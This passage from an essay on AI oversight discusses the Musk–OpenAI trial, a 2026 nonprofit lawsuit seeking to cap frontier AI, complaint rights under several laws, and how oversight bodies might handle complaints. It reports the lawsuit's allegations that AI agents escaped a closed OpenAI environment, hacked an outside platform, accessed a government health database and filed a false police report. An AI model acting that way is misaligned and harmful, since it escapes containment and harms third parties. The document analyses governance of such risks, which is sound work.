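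The trial still gave the public evidence, though not an answer. The most damaging to OpenAI was a November 2017 journal entry in which Brockman acknowledged that the company could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later. Altman admitted under cross-examination to having "told the occasional lie". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described spending months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception by Altman, then said he regretted his part in the episode.

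If the court had dismissed the case on written filings in 2024, much of this evidence would have stayed in private files. Courts usually decide early whether a claim was filed in time, because that can avoid a trial. But when a developer holds facts that matter to the public, an early dismissal can keep them private, so three weeks of hearings that leave the main question unanswered may serve people better. People still have to judge the evidence for themselves, and Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expect them to do so while the question of what OpenAI now is waits "indefinitely" in the courts.

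Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because he thought the verdict set a precedent "to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Press coverage doesn't mention a filing. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the start date of the limitations period is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow legal point, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial.

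### What the attorneys general obtained

Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had declined to join Musk's suit, but he and his counterpart in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had spent nearly a year negotiating with the company over its restructuring. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond its shareholders'. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of it. Microsoft holds 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

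The two attorneys general attached conditions. Bonta set them out in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware did so in a statement that it did not object. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can order OpenAI to hold back a model. The attorneys general also get advance notice of major changes to the company's governance.

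Someone who cares mainly about safe AI might reasonably prefer these conditions to anything Musk could have won. But they apply only from now on, so they do not settle whether OpenAI broke its earlier promises, and members of the public cannot enforce them. If OpenAI's safety committee let an unsafe model through and both officials did nothing, an outsider who sued would probably face the question of standing that Musk's case left undecided.

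### A request to freeze AI development

The suit of 12 November 2026 asks for far more than Musk did. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the defendants from developing or deploying systems more capable than the companies' best systems on the day of filing, and to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) and Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026) describe these requests.

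Their lawyers rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they attack:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
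- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their own developers may be unable to contain

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property.

The plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly closed environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI did not discover this for days. The plaintiffs add that agents later gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. They quote Dario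 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of real control problems persuasive but the case for this particular injunction much harder to make. One reason is that developers can control a system adequately without understanding it completely, as people do with aircraft and medicines. The judge may never reach this argument on the merits, because the companies have at least three procedural defences.

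Since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show a loss of money or property to have standing under California's Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits allege that advances in AI forced them to divert resources from planned work, as Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reports. The California Supreme Court accepted the same kind of loss in 2023. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, it held that a group can sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided the spending was not preparation for the lawsuit. A year later, in the mifepristone case, the US Supreme Court took the opposite view for federal courts, writing that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The nonprofits therefore have good reason to be in state court. If the companies moved the case to federal court and the nonprofits lacked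 standing there, the federal judge would ordinarily have to send it back.

**Deference to regulators.** California judges may decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy or do an agency's job. A judge could well respond that way to a request to cap the abilities of the leading AI systems. The earlier test, whether a limit's purpose requires the body to stop, gives a mixed result here. Deferring to a regulator makes sense if one exists, but no agency in California licenses AI models, and Congress has not passed comprehensive AI legislation. But BNN Bloomberg's *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) notes that Democrats had just won back Congress while stressing the need to regulate AI, so a judge could plausibly leave the question to the new Congress. A judge could also refuse the cap but still rule on the narrowest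 of the five practices, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, without taking over AI policy.

**Federal pre-emption.** Federal law can displace state law that covers the same ground. AI companies have had mixed results with this defence in disputes about training data. In 2024 a judge dismissed unfair-competition claims against OpenAI because federal copyright law already covered them, according to Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). In Reddit's suit against Anthropic, a court in the same district held that copyright law did not displace similar claims and returned the case to state court, as Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* reports. No federal statute displaces state law on AI safety as the Copyright Act does on copying, so this looks like the weakest of the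 three defences, unless Congress passes such a statute while the case is pending.

Law360's headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* suggests that lawyers also doubt anyone can sue over a disaster that has not happened. The incidents already in the complaint help the nonprofits answer this objection, though more for the hacking claim than for the superintelligence claim.

By the day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court, according to Bot Mutiny, so none of these defences had been tried. Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately reply, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). OpenAI has used threshold arguments before. When a woman sued it under the same California law over a murder-suicide, it asked the federal judge to dismiss or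 pause the case while a similar one went ahead in state court, according to Mealey's' *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). Mealey's' *Colorado River Doesn’t Require Abstention In OpenAI Murder-Suicide Case* (2026) reports that the judge refused.

An earlier plaintiff who tried to stop an AI product in advance got less of a hearing than Musk did. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes asking a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it had the safety measures it had itself called for. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, which appears to be the same suit, the judge considered a motion to dismiss under the rule that covers standing and denied the plaintiff's request for oral argument. A plaintiff in that position may never get an answer about the safety measures.

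### Who can bring a safety complaint

Most people worried about an AI system will not sue, but will write to a regulator if they can find one with power over the matter. The main laws differ widely in the rights they give these people.

| Law | Who can complain | Who can enforce it | What the complainant can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for AI systems | Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act | National market surveillance authorities, which police products | That the authority take the complaint into account |
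| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Companies that build products on the model; a scientific panel can also send alerts | The European Commission, through its AI Office | No set right to a decision |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office | Only the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No formal right for the public | Only the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Nothing |

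The EU right in the first row is the broadest, because Article 85 of the AI Act does not require the complainant to have suffered harm. But it is weaker than the equivalent right under the EU's data-protection law, which requires an authority to tell complainants the outcome and lets them go to court if it does not deal with the complaint. The AI Act has no matching duty. Many of the complaints people might want to make would also be premature, since the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

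The second row covers the powerful general-purpose models that the San Francisco plaintiffs fear. A citizen who complains to a national authority about one of these models has probably gone to the wrong body, but the AI Office can act without a formal complaint. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about agents that hacked outside organisations. According to that report, legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. If the Act does not apply, this inquiry will also end without a finding on whether the companies did anything wrong.

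SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns some corporate promises into legal obligations. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue, but everyone else depends on the attorney general to enforce the law.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous. When Fortune asked the attorney general's office whether it was investigating, the office would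 neither confirm nor deny it. No enforcement action over the release seems to have followed.

What OpenAI promised and whether it kept that promise were small questions that could be answered. The law let one official take them to court but did not require him to explain why he had not. Investigations are kept secret because publicity can harm a company that turns out to be innocent, but that reason no longer applies once the office decides to do nothing. A two-line notice saying that the office read the framework as OpenAI did, or that it had looked into the matter and would not sue, would harm nobody except perhaps OpenAI, which wrote the ambiguous sentence.

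Elected officials use their own powers to sue. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, partly to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Tuoi Tre News reports that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. State officials are much less likely than nonprofits to lose on standing, so these suits are more likely to get a ruling on the merits.

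### Answers that did not settle a dispute

A ruling on the substance does not always calm a dispute. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon issued designations under two laws, and a different court had power over each. In August a federal court in California ruled that the first designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

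Both courts dealt largely with the substance of the dispute. People who think the Pentagon punished a company for its views can cite the first ruling, and those who think a supplier must not restrict the military can cite the second. Jurisdiction also affected the result, because no single court could weigh both designations together. Still, the argument continued after both rulings, which shows that an answer does not always end a dispute about AI.

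### Does AI oversight need the public?

The fifth premise holds only if AI oversight depends on public support more than other kinds of oversight do, or has less of that support to lose.

The clearest difference is that developers hold the facts. Anyone can photograph a polluted river, but the July incident became public because OpenAI acknowledged it and Hugging Face, the company its agents had hacked, published its findings. Transparency laws could narrow this gap, but they are vulnerable to legal challenge. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a challenge by SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, to a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. Legal experts fear that an appeals court's ruling on free speech could undermine disclosure laws across the country, even if the company loses.

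A regulator in this position relies on company insiders, and on outsiders who notice something odd, to tell it where to look. They have less reason to report anything if they think nobody will examine it. An engineer deciding whether to risk a career by reporting a skipped test may well ask what happened to the last person who did. This is the best version of the fifth premise, and it concerns a much smaller group than the general public. It is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured whether unanswered complaints about AI deter later ones.

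AI also changes faster than cases move. The events behind Musk's claims date from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, and by the time the jury ruled, ChatGPT was more than three years old. A finding about one model can be obsolete before a court reaches it, and if the developer has withdrawn the model, a judge may decide that there is nothing left to rule on. The San Francisco plaintiffs partly avoid this problem by asking for a cap relative to a date, which still makes sense when new models replace old ones. But delay still hurts them, because the companies may release something above the cap in any month, and a late order would have to take away products that people already use.

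Some oversight works without public support or a court ruling. After Florida's request in September, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. No court had ruled by then, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause. A developer that fears an attorney general will often change its conduct whatever voters think of the office. But most attorneys general are elected, so public opinion eventually affects them.

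Public trust is low in the United States. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the countries surveyed, compared with an average of 54%.

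Low trust in government could make a dismissal by a new AI office more damaging, because the office may have no goodwill to draw on, as Gibson's work on courts suggests. It could also make the dismissal matter less, because people who already expect little may hardly react. These polls cannot show which is right, because their questions are about "the government" and not about any court or agency that closes disputes, and someone who distrusts Congress on AI might still trust a judge in Oakland.

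No study found so far measures trust in a court or regulator before and after a ruling on AI. The San Francisco case offers an unusually good chance to run one because a decision is expected. Researchers could ask Californians now how much they trust the state's courts, its attorney general and the five companies, then ask the same people again after the first ruling on whether the suit can go ahead. A panel in a state with less news coverage would provide a rough comparison. If the judge dismisses the case for lack of standing, the researchers would learn how people react to a procedural ending. If the judge lets it proceed, they would have to wait for an answer.

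## How AI oversight bodies could open and close disputes

The sixth step of the argument is that AI oversight bodies should build their processes to answer complaints. Lawmakers are still designing many of these bodies. On 19 November 2026, three members of the US Congress, from both parties, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require leading developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. They are still asking for comments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Another bipartisan bill would create a new reviewing body (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Drafters of such laws have to decide which complaints to accept and what a complainant receives at the end. Each choice takes staff time, and somebody will try to exploit it.

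### A framework from Sweden

*Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) deals with government agencies that want an AI system to be accurate, explainable, fair and lawful, but can't have all of these at once. The Swedish Public Employment Service, for example, uses a neural network to judge how close jobseekers are to finding work, which affects the help they get. The network was right 68% of the time, while a simpler model that staff could explain more easily was right 66% of the time.

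De Fine Licht's method begins by throwing out options. An agency drops any system that is worse than another in one respect and better in none, and any that comes out worse under every reasonable reading of a vague word like "fair". If several systems remain and each is better in a different way, no formula can rank them, so the agency should choose through a fair process. That process has to meet six conditions:

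- the agency publishes its decisions and its reasons
- the reasons rest on evidence and principles that everyone affected could accept
- the people affected take part, including those whom agencies usually leave out
- participants deal with each other on fair terms, with help for anyone new to this kind of argument
- people can challenge a decision, and the agency can revise it
- somebody enforces the other five conditions

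Settling a dispute on procedural grounds often fails to meet these conditions. Strict standing rules exclude people whom a decision affects, a two-line rejection gives no usable reasons, and a deadline can prevent anyone from correcting a mistake.

De Fine Licht's framework relies on Rawls's pure procedural justice, which suits a choice between two imperfect systems but cannot establish whether a developer finished a test. An oversight body could use the framework to decide who may complain or how to divide its inspectors' time, but would still have to look at the test logs. The framework is also a philosophical proposal that de Fine Licht applied to one agency, and nobody has shown that following it makes people trust an agency more. De Fine Licht expects it would, citing Tyler among others, but the Swedish experiments on acceptance give reason to expect a smaller effect.

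The elimination step is useful for rejection letters. A letter that names another body able to act is better for the complainant than a bare rejection and takes perhaps ten minutes longer to write. Strictly, the step does not eliminate the bare letter, because it is quicker to write, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending its use.

### Which complaints get in

One remedy for strict standing rules is to let associations complain on the public's behalf, as the European Court of Human Rights did for the KlimaSeniorinnen. Britain has a version of this for consumer markets. Government-designated consumer bodies can send the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to be harming consumers, under *General functions of the CMA*, a part of the Enterprise Act 2002.

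Parliament has since extended the idea to the internet, a closer model for AI. The *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) took effect on 31 December 2025. They let organisations complain to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, about online services that risk significant harm to the public or to free expression. Ofcom checks each organisation against four criteria instead of working from an approved list. The organisation must represent users or the public, be independent of the companies Ofcom regulates, contribute to public discussion as an expert on online safety, and be likely to follow Ofcom's guidance.

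The UK government's *Super-complaints eligible entity criteria and procedural requirements* (2025) says ministers wanted strong complaints that would not overwhelm Ofcom, the regulator. After consulting, they dropped a plan to make organisations give 30 days' notice, and replaced a test of experience with one of expertise so that new groups could qualify. Some respondents thought the proposals did more to manage Ofcom's workload than to let valid complaints in.

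The criteria can still exclude organisations with good evidence of harm, which is the problem they were supposed to solve. The consumer group Which? (2025) told Ofcom that its draft guidance would make complaining "very challenging" for such organisations. For example, a charity might notice that an online service is harming older people but have published nothing about online safety. Ofcom's *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026) confirms that the charity would still have to meet all four criteria. An AI body that copied this scheme would reject some complaints for lack of expertise instead of lack of standing. Ofcom may look at an issue outside the formal process even when the organisation is ineligible, and an AI body should do that routinely.

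Letting associations bring complaints also means that a company could pay a friendly group to complain about a rival. Under the UK rules, money from a regulated company does not disqualify a group, because technology firms fund so many charities. When several groups complain together, Ofcom checks only the lead group. Making every group publish its funders would be a simple precaution. The UK government also expects super-complaints to concern a single service only in exceptional cases. But complaints about a single developer of the most capable AI models should be normal, because so few companies build them.

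American courts give some victims of fraud a deadline that starts when the facts come out. This protects outsiders, but the parties can then argue over when the facts came out, as in Musk's case. An AI oversight body could avoid much of that argument by starting the deadline from a public event. For example, the deadline could run from the day of release if developers had to post a standard form that day listing every test their safety framework requires and whether they have finished it. An honest developer would then get an early and certain deadline for claims against it. Without a form, a company could claim that a brief mention in an appendix had started the deadline.

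Most of the burden would fall on developers, who would have to keep records for longer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that they keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make these available to investigators. The logs can be huge and may contain customers' private data, so there should be a final cut-off for disputes, perhaps five years after release, whatever the developer disclosed.

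A complainant whose filing is incomplete should get a chance to correct it. The IETF refused Bernstein's complaint for months over a paragraph that it eventually decided to ignore. One message that lists every defect and allows two weeks for corrections would take an official an hour or two. People could abuse this by filing an empty form on the last day and completing it later, so the first filing should at least name the developer and the act the complaint is about.

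Forwarding a complaint to the right body protects people who cannot be expected to know which office covers what. In the United States, a federal court without jurisdiction can transfer a case to a federal court that has it, and the case keeps its original filing date. National authorities in the EU would need to do the same with complaints about general-purpose models, which belong with the AI Office. Transfers require agreements about confidential material, and they tempt officials to pass on complaints that look difficult. The body that sends a complaint should stay responsible for it until the other accepts it in writing, so that the complaint is not passed around indefinitely.

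The most ambitious measure is a fact-finding track that cannot lead to a penalty. After a plane crash, investigators who neither run airlines nor regulate them work out what happened in order to prevent another. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. It endorses a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU AI Act by keeping incident reports separate from liability and creating independent investigators. This would suit late complaints well, because a deadline exists partly to free a company from the threat of punishment, and an inquiry that cannot punish anyone does not bring that threat back.

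Unlike a plane crash, a skipped test leaves no wreckage, which weakens the comparison with aviation. Investigators would depend on what developers report, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of the jurisdictions in its sample had no duty to report serious AI incidents and the rest had an incomplete one. Even a complete duty would probably miss a skipped test that hurt nobody, because the study defines the trigger for reporting as harm that has already happened. The EU requires providers to investigate incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that no specific rule requires AI system providers to report their findings. An investigator would therefore need the legal power to demand records.

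Companies could also abuse protection from liability. One that has broken a promise could report itself to escape enforcement. The protection should therefore cover only what people tell the investigators, and an enforcement office should remain free to prove the same facts from other evidence.

### What people get when a dispute ends

The simplest closing measure is a deadline for the body's reply, which stops complaints from going unread. The CMA has 90 days to publish its response to a super-complaint. Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether an organisation is eligible, or 15 if the organisation qualified within the past five years, and then normally 90 days to deal with the complaint. The whole process should take 120 days, according to a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025). Ofcom may pause the time limit only while it waits for information from the complainant.

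A deadline guarantees a reply, but the reply need not settle whether the complaint was right. The CMA has to state how it proposes to deal with the complaint and whether it will act, so it could comply by announcing that it will do nothing. Officials who are short of time may also rush the hard cases to meet the deadline. Abiri recommends short, published timelines and thinks that silence should not count as a refusal. The opposite rule has some merit, because a complainant can at least appeal against a refusal. Sending any overdue complaint straight to a reviewer would meet both concerns.

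Bodies can also answer one narrow question instead of the whole complaint. This would help when a dispute mixes a checkable fact with a large disagreement about risk, as most disputes over AI safety do. An inspector can answer "Had the company finished this test by the day it released the model?" in weeks, while nobody can say when "Is the model safe?" will have an agreed answer. But whoever words the question has a lot of power. The IETF's steering group asked whether the chairs had properly declared consensus, so it never had to consider the encryption. Complainants should be able to propose their own wording, and the body should publish it next to its own.

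If its statute allows, an agency can go further and publish a non-binding merits statement on whether the developer met its obligation. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a similar role outside government for an independent foundation, which would read AI companies' accounts of who controls their systems and publish its judgment on whether those accounts hold up. Its members would come from AI safety research, public health, institutional investment, law and an industry that uses AI. The foundation could not stop a company from releasing a model, but everyone would see if the company did so without a good account of who controls it.

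Getting such a statement right takes about as much work as a binding decision. It can also be unfair to the developer, because it may damage the developer's reputation but has no legal force, so no court will review it. The developer needs a chance to reply before publication and someone to appeal to afterwards. The statement also conflicts with the aviation model, in which accident investigators avoid assigning blame so that people will talk to them. An engineer who knows that an interview may lead to a published finding of a broken promise will speak as carefully as a defendant. The body can reduce this problem by having investigators publish only facts and asking other staff to compare those facts with the promise. The problem remains when the facts alone show that the promise was broken, for example when the developer promised to finish a test and nobody finished it.

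At a minimum, an oversight body should publish a few plain sentences about what it did not decide and who can still raise the question. This notice takes perhaps half an hour to write and needs to go out with the decision, before either side has publicized its own interpretation of the result. The main danger is that officials will paste the same paragraph into every decision until nobody reads it.

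The people who review a decision should have taken no part in it, unlike Wouters in the IETF dispute. A small AI office may not have enough specialists for this, so two offices could lend each other reviewers. Developers with large legal departments will ask for reviews to delay bad news. They will gain less from doing so if the body publishes its decision first and marks it as under review.

A public register of open questions would list every dispute that ended without an answer, the reason it did, and the name of anyone who could still act. It would address the loss that builds up as unanswered disputes disappear one at a time. No AI regulator seems to keep one, but several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, and research on these is discouraging. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026. But *Algorithm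 Registers*, a study based on 27 interviews and 33 policy documents in the Netherlands, found that public organisations disclose selectively, and that watchdog groups and oversight authorities do not currently find the registers useful.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 systems in the Canadian government's first AI register and concluded that the register offered "visibility without contestability". The entries describe what the tools can do but leave out most of what a critic would want, such as how much discretion officials keep, what training they get and how uncertain the results are. The paper lists no field for explaining how to challenge a system.

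*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a German study, reviews several explanations. The office that fills in the register usually also runs the system, and nobody has to check its entries. Openness leads to accountability only if a critical audience can interpret the information and act on it. Some scholars call the result "ethics theater". Registers do seem to prompt reflection inside the agencies that fill them in, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of China and the UK, also argues that registering shapes behaviour.

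A register of open questions would fail in the same way if officials chose the entries, because each entry is a small admission that something is unresolved. Complaints should therefore go on the register automatically when they arrive. However, early publication lets anyone attach an accusation to a company's name on an official website. Ofcom took this risk seriously when it decided that it would usually publish information about a super-complaint only after checking that the organisation is eligible. A register could show only the question and the date until the body has checked that the complaint is not frivolous, though there are so few leading developers that readers will often guess the name. The entries should be written for the journalists, lawyers and legislative staff who might act on them, since few other people will read them.

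### Which measures have experiments behind them

| Measure | Relevant experiments | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Standing for associations | Only indirect: people like having a say | UK super-complaints |
| Time limits that run from disclosure | None | American fraud cases |
| Chance to correct a filing | None | Ofcom's requests for more information |
| Transfer to the right body | None | US federal courts |
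| Separate fact-finding | None | Air accident investigation |
| Reply by a fixed date | None | The CMA and Ofcom |
| One narrow question | None | The IETF |
| Non-binding merits statement | Mixed: in Sevier's Study 2, it helped only when the court took an award away | Some American election rulings |
| Plain reasons | Discouraging: explanations added little in the Swedish scenarios | The Internet Architecture Board's notice |
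| Register of open questions | None | Government algorithm registers |
| Review by new people | Indirect: a biased organiser lowered acceptance in Swedish classrooms | Courts of appeal |

The case for most of the listed measures rests on analogy. The experiments on plain reasons and merits statements, which come closest to testing what a body publishes when it closes a dispute, give little reason to expect a large gain in trust. However, no experiment has tested a notice of what a body left undecided, which would correct a specific misunderstanding. The better reason for most of these measures is O'Neill's point that people need to know which developers keep their obligations. A body that adopts them should not promise its funders that its approval ratings will rise.

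### A late complaint in two offices

Suppose a developer's safety framework commits it to testing, before any release, whether a new model can break into computer networks. The test has nine scenarios. The developer releases the model on 2 March, and the accompanying report describes the test as "substantially complete". The deadline for complaints is 90 days after release, 31 May. On 31 July, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety complains that the developer released the model before finishing the test. The nonprofit itself has not suffered any harm. The times and staff hours below are invented, but the 120-day schedule is borrowed from Ofcom.

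In the strict office, a clerk logs the complaint on day 9. On day 25 a lawyer checks the dates and notes that the complaint is 61 days late and that the nonprofit is not personally affected. On day 34 the office sends a standard letter giving both reasons. The nonprofit asks for a second look, and the same lawyer confirms the decision on day 62. The whole process takes nine hours of staff time. The developer probably never hears about the complaint, and nobody opens the test logs.

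The other office, which uses the measures described above, handles the same complaint like this:

| Day | What the answering office does | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Acknowledges the complaint and puts it on the public register | 1 |
| 8 | Asks the nonprofit to identify the promise it means, and gets an answer a week later | 3 |
| 30 | Accepts the nonprofit as an association, decides that the complaint is too late for a penalty, and publishes its reasons | 8 |
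| 33 | Opens a fact-finding inquiry into one question and asks the developer for the test logs | 5 |
| 33–95 | Reads the logs and interviews four engineers, with a ten-day pause while the developer finds missing files | 70 |
| 100 | Sends a draft to both sides for factual corrections | 12 |
| 130 | Publishes the answer | 18 |
| 165 | Two officials from outside the inquiry review the answer at the developer's request | 20 |

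On day 30 an official had to decide when the time limit began. This office counts from disclosure, but the official thought the phrase "substantially complete" would have alerted a careful reader on the day of release. A more generous official might have disagreed, and the developer could then have been fined. Using the standard form would have avoided this doubt.

The inquiry finds that the developer had finished seven scenarios by the release date and completed the other two 11 days later. Neither result changed its assessment of the model. The office publishes this notice:

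> The developer released the model before finishing the test that its framework required. We cannot impose a penalty, because the complaint arrived after the deadline. We have not decided whether the model is safe or whether the framework is strict enough. The attorney general can still bring a case. Anyone with new evidence about the test can send it to us.

The nonprofit was right and faces no penalty. The developer has an official finding against it, but also a published record that the missing scenarios revealed nothing alarming. If the logs had shown that all nine scenarios were finished, the office would have had to publish that too, and the complaint would have damaged the nonprofit's credibility.

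The answering office spent 137 hours, about 15 times as many as the strict office. Most of the difference came from finding and checking the answer, which took 125 hours. Acknowledging the complaint, letting the nonprofit correct it and giving full reasons took the other 12, only three more than the strict office needed to refuse twice.

The answering office recovers some of that money if other people complain about the same release. The strict office would spend another nine hours on each new complaint, while the answering office could reply with its existing finding in about an hour. The two offices would have spent the same by the seventeenth complaint. Most releases will not attract that many, so an answering office should expect to spend more.

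The office also cannot fully investigate every complaint. With 20 staff, it would have about 32,000 working hours a year, and fully investigating 300 complaints would take 41,100. If it spent 12 hours on each complaint and fully investigated 40 of them, it would need 8,600 hours, about a quarter of its time. It would write to the other 260 complainants to explain that it had not looked into the facts because it was short of staff. Their complaints would still close without an answer, but the office would have been honest about why, and the questions would stay on the register, where a journalist or a better-funded office could find them.

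### Prejudging, floods and delay

Developers will object that a published finding prejudges later cases. If the answering office has announced that a company broke its promise in March, the company may doubt that it will get a fair hearing over a release in September. The doubt is reasonable, and complainants have cause for it too, because a finding that the company kept its word would make the office reluctant to reopen the matter. Findings should therefore describe the evidence on a given date and not bind anyone later. The staff who made them should not decide a penalty case against the same company. An office of 20 people may manage this separation for one developer but will struggle if it investigates all the large ones every year. That difficulty is the best argument for a separate investigating body, which the review board now before Congress might become.

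A flood of complaints is a more serious risk now than when Britain invented super-complaints, because anyone, including a rival developer, can use an AI system to write a plausible complaint in minutes. In the UK, an organisation can submit only one super-complaint to Ofcom every six months, though it can ask to replace a pending complaint with a more urgent one. This limit works because few organisations qualify. A body open to everyone would need to group complaints about the same release and keep the power to refuse an investigation, but it should have to disclose what it has not investigated.

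The third objection is delay. In the worked case, the answer came 130 days after the complaint and nine months after the release, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. Some respondents to a UK government consultation argued that any complicated process lets real harm continue in the meantime. But a complaint need not hold up enforcement. Ofcom can move straight to an investigation or penalties if the danger is urgent, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. In less urgent cases, people can still learn from a late answer about an old model whether the developer keeps its promises, which is useful when the next model comes out. The strict office is much faster, and a complainant who only wants to know where to go next may reasonably prefer its letter on day 34, provided that it names a place to go.

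The hardest objection to answer is that an office could acknowledge every complaint, publish its reasons in plain language and meet every deadline while developers carry on as before. Abiri warns that organisations often earn respect by displaying procedures that change little, a pattern the sociologist Lauren Edelman documented in American workplaces. Abiri also points to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board has made those decisions more transparent, but it still depends on Meta for its data and for carrying out its rulings. An ineffective process is worse than none if it wrongly persuades people that somebody is checking developers. The failure is also hard to detect from outside, because complainants would be satisfied and surveys of them would suggest the process was working well.

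The remedy has to be a measure of effects that the office does not control. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed. For AI oversight, it would record how often a finding led a developer to finish a test, delay a release or rewrite a framework, or led a prosecutor to act. The numbers will be ambiguous, because a developer that fears the office may behave well before anyone complains. But if five years of findings had changed nothing, legislators would have good reason to give the office stronger powers or close it. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a similar rule for the foundation, which would have to dissolve and announce the reason if no AI company or investment fund had taken part after two years.
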